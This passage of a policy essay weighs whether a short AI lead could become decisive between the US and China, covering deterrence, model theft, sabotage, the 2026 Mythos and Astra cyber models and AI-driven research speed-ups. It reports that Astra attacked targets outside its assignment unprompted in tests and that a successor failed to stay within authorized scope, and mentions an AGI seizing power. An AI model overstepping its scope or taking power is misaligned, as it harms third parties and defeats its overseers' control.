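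A general speed-up of 34 times is hard to reach, because the slow parts of a process soon dominate. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If 5% of the time it takes to develop and field a weapon goes into steps that AI cannot shorten, such as test flights, building a production line or training crews, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 20-fold, even if everything else takes no time. A 34-fold speed-up requires these steps to take less than 3% of the time. Advocates of the first-mover thesis would answer that superintelligent AI could shorten these steps too by running robots and factories. That may eventually be right, but the leader would need those robots and factories within the seven months.

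Small forces have sometimes beaten large ones without outproducing them. In Grace's discussion, one participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered a great empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that the Spaniards had depended on disease and many local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AGI would have allies too and might take power by advising one side in a war between humans. The argument from production doesn't account for such victories, though the Spaniards' lead over the people they conquered was much longer than seven months.

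### Deterrence, theft and sabotage

To dominate another nuclear power, the leader in AI would have to escape its retaliation. Rendall and colleagues describe analysts' worries that AI might make this possible, either by finding an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them, or by creating an impenetrable missile defense. Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such schemes. But he fears, according to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that AGI could put weapons of mass destruction into many more hands and weaken social cohesion.

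Fearon has arithmetic on his side. Imagine that the defender has 300 nuclear weapons and that the attacker can destroy each one with a probability of 99%. The chance that at least one survives is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

At 99.9% per weapon, the chance is still 26%. Few leaders would accept a one-in-four risk of losing a city, especially with a weapon they could not fully test without revealing it.

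The calculation assumes that the weapons survive or fail independently. An attack on the system that transmits launch orders might disable all of them or none. So something like a cyberattack on command and control threatens deterrence more than better missiles do, and it needs no new factories. The defender can respond with measures such as separate communication systems or officers who can launch without orders from the capital, but these make an accidental war more likely.

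Even if deterrence holds, it protects a country only against the most extreme outcome. A nuclear power's missiles will prevent an invasion, but the country can still fall far behind in wealth, influence and conventional arms. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons when it collapsed. Fearon's argument therefore supports step 6 if "decisive strategic advantage" is used in Bostrom's sense, but does little to support step 5 if "dominance" includes lasting economic and technological superiority.

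A rival that sees itself losing also has options short of nuclear war, such as stealing the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* describes a widely used framework that sorts AI companies' security into five levels, the highest of which can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. People generally place the leading labs at level two or three. A state that stole a model's weights would have the model at once, but it would need enough chips to run it and enough skill to improve it. The labs may become more secure, perhaps with the help of AI, but according to the paper, no quick fix could bring them to the top levels within a few months.

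The other option is sabotage, from covert interference to missile strikes on data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such an attack appeals more to a government the more it believes its opponent is about to gain a decisive advantage. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors have proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which nobody builds superintelligence because rivals would disable the project. *Against racing to AGI* replies that sabotage could delay AI but probably not stop it for good, since algorithms and chips would keep improving until a project no longer needed a conspicuous data center.

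So a short lead may fail to become a long one because the follower refuses to wait, which is hardly reassuring. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability like planes or missiles. Each side might believe it would win, or might have lost control of its own networks without knowing it. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make a state quick to shoot in a crisis. Goldstein and Salib add that a government might attack just because it expected its opponent to leap ahead.

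A very fast takeoff would create a different problem for the leader, which must control its AI to dominate anyone with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the faster the systems improve one another, the greater the risk that nobody controls them. In that case no country would have a decisive strategic advantage, so step 6 would be true, but no Chinese official would welcome the outcome.

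Graylin rejects the first-mover thesis. He argues that AI has no finish line and that competitors will copy any advance, and he points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Even if the United States built superintelligence first, he writes, the advantage could vanish within weeks or months unless the government was willing to launch an untested all-out strike, which would bring devastating retaliation.

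His points about delay and retaliation are good. His point that the race has no finish line is weaker, because a lead can matter in a race without an end, as it does in the example of accelerating progress. The nuclear comparison only partly supports him. The Soviet Union got the bomb after four years, and the United States did not dominate the Soviets in the meantime. But the first atomic bombs were few and hard to deliver, and they did not help American scientists design better ones.

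### Mythos and Astra

In 2026, two models gave American companies strong cyber capabilities before most of their rivals had them. Neither model was AGI, but each briefly created this kind of lead in a field where users can gain an advantage from a better model without building anything.

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organizations for defensive work. Its exclusive position was short, as OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. Graylin wrote that GPT-5.5 was as good at cyber tasks and open to all users, and that unauthorized people had reportedly used Mythos. Independent tests broadly support his claim about cyber tasks. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos on hacking puzzles, though worse in software engineering.

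The company that caught up within weeks was American, and Chinese labs took longer. Kimi K3, released three months after Mythos, was still well behind the best American models in cyber capabilities. The Mythos case supports the Chinese argument if the question is whether Anthropic could keep a monopoly, but not if it is whether the United States could keep a lead of several months.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a similar case. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber, the highest in the company's safety framework. OpenAI released the model in stages from 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The claim that OpenAI leads in cyber comes from OpenAI itself. In general ability, it had no clear lead even among American companies,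 since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored the same 53 points on Artificial Analysis's index a few days later.

A leader that has to stop and repair models it can't reliably control loses some of its lead, or at least some of its ability to use it. Britain's AISI tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of the simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report.

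Public reactions in China were mixed and often indirect. When Liang met his investors, only weeks after Anthropic introduced Mythos, he still expected Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI to be temporary. In October, after Astra's release, Zhang Yaqin estimated that China was just two to three months behind. Neither man seemed to think a rival had gained a decisive weapon, although Liang was talking about coding agents and Zhang about AI in general.

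Chinese officials treated cyber capability as something to guard in their draft export rules. Tencent and Moonshot did the same when they weakened the cyber functions of their new models. These steps conflict with the idea that nobody can keep a capability to themselves long enough for it to matter. China and the United States also agreed in September to hold talks on AI. Axios reported that the American account of the agreement included a channel for AI incidents. The two governments had several reasons to talk, so the agreement doesn't show whether Beijing regarded Mythos or Astra as a strategic threat.

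No government is known to have tried to use either model to dominate a rival, so 2026 does not show that a lead of months cannot be decisive. The two companies limited access, sold safer versions and gave defenders time to repair their systems. If an intelligence agency did use one of the models to enter foreign networks, the operation would be secret, and its victims might not find out for years. The cases are decent evidence that one company's lead in cyber can disappear quickly and that the company may choose not to exploit it, but they do not show what would happen if a country had AGI and wanted to use it against a rival.

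### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

A lead of months is most likely to become decisive if AI makes AI research much faster. By late 2026 AI was doing a large part of the work at the leading labs. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

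The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had what it calls an automated research intern. People set the priorities, and the system carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

These figures describe how much work AI does, but research can speed up by much less. If coding takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. The other 60% of their time goes into choosing questions, waiting for experiments on scarce chips and judging the results.

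Outside evidence suggests that these other tasks are still a bottleneck. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied software developers in general and found, according to MIT Sloan, that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%.

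If AI were greatly speeding up its own development, the best models should be improving at an increasing rate. On Epoch AI's index, progress sped up in 2024 but has been fairly steady since. The length of tasks that models can do now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, but part of that acceleration probably came from new reasoning methods and much more spending on compute.

Rendall and colleagues think we are arguably seeing the early stages of a self-reinforcing process, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. The evidence fits that explanation, but it also fits one in which AI makes researchers more productive while each further advance gets harder to find, so the pace of progress stays about the same. It would be hard to tell the two apart until AI could also do the parts of research that people still do.

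If a lab's research suddenly sped up, the results would appear first in its unreleased models, and the public would probably find out later. Followers would speed up too, so the effect on the lead would depend on how much more, if at all, the better model speeds up research than the slightly worse one does. No published study has measured this difference for American and Chinese labs.
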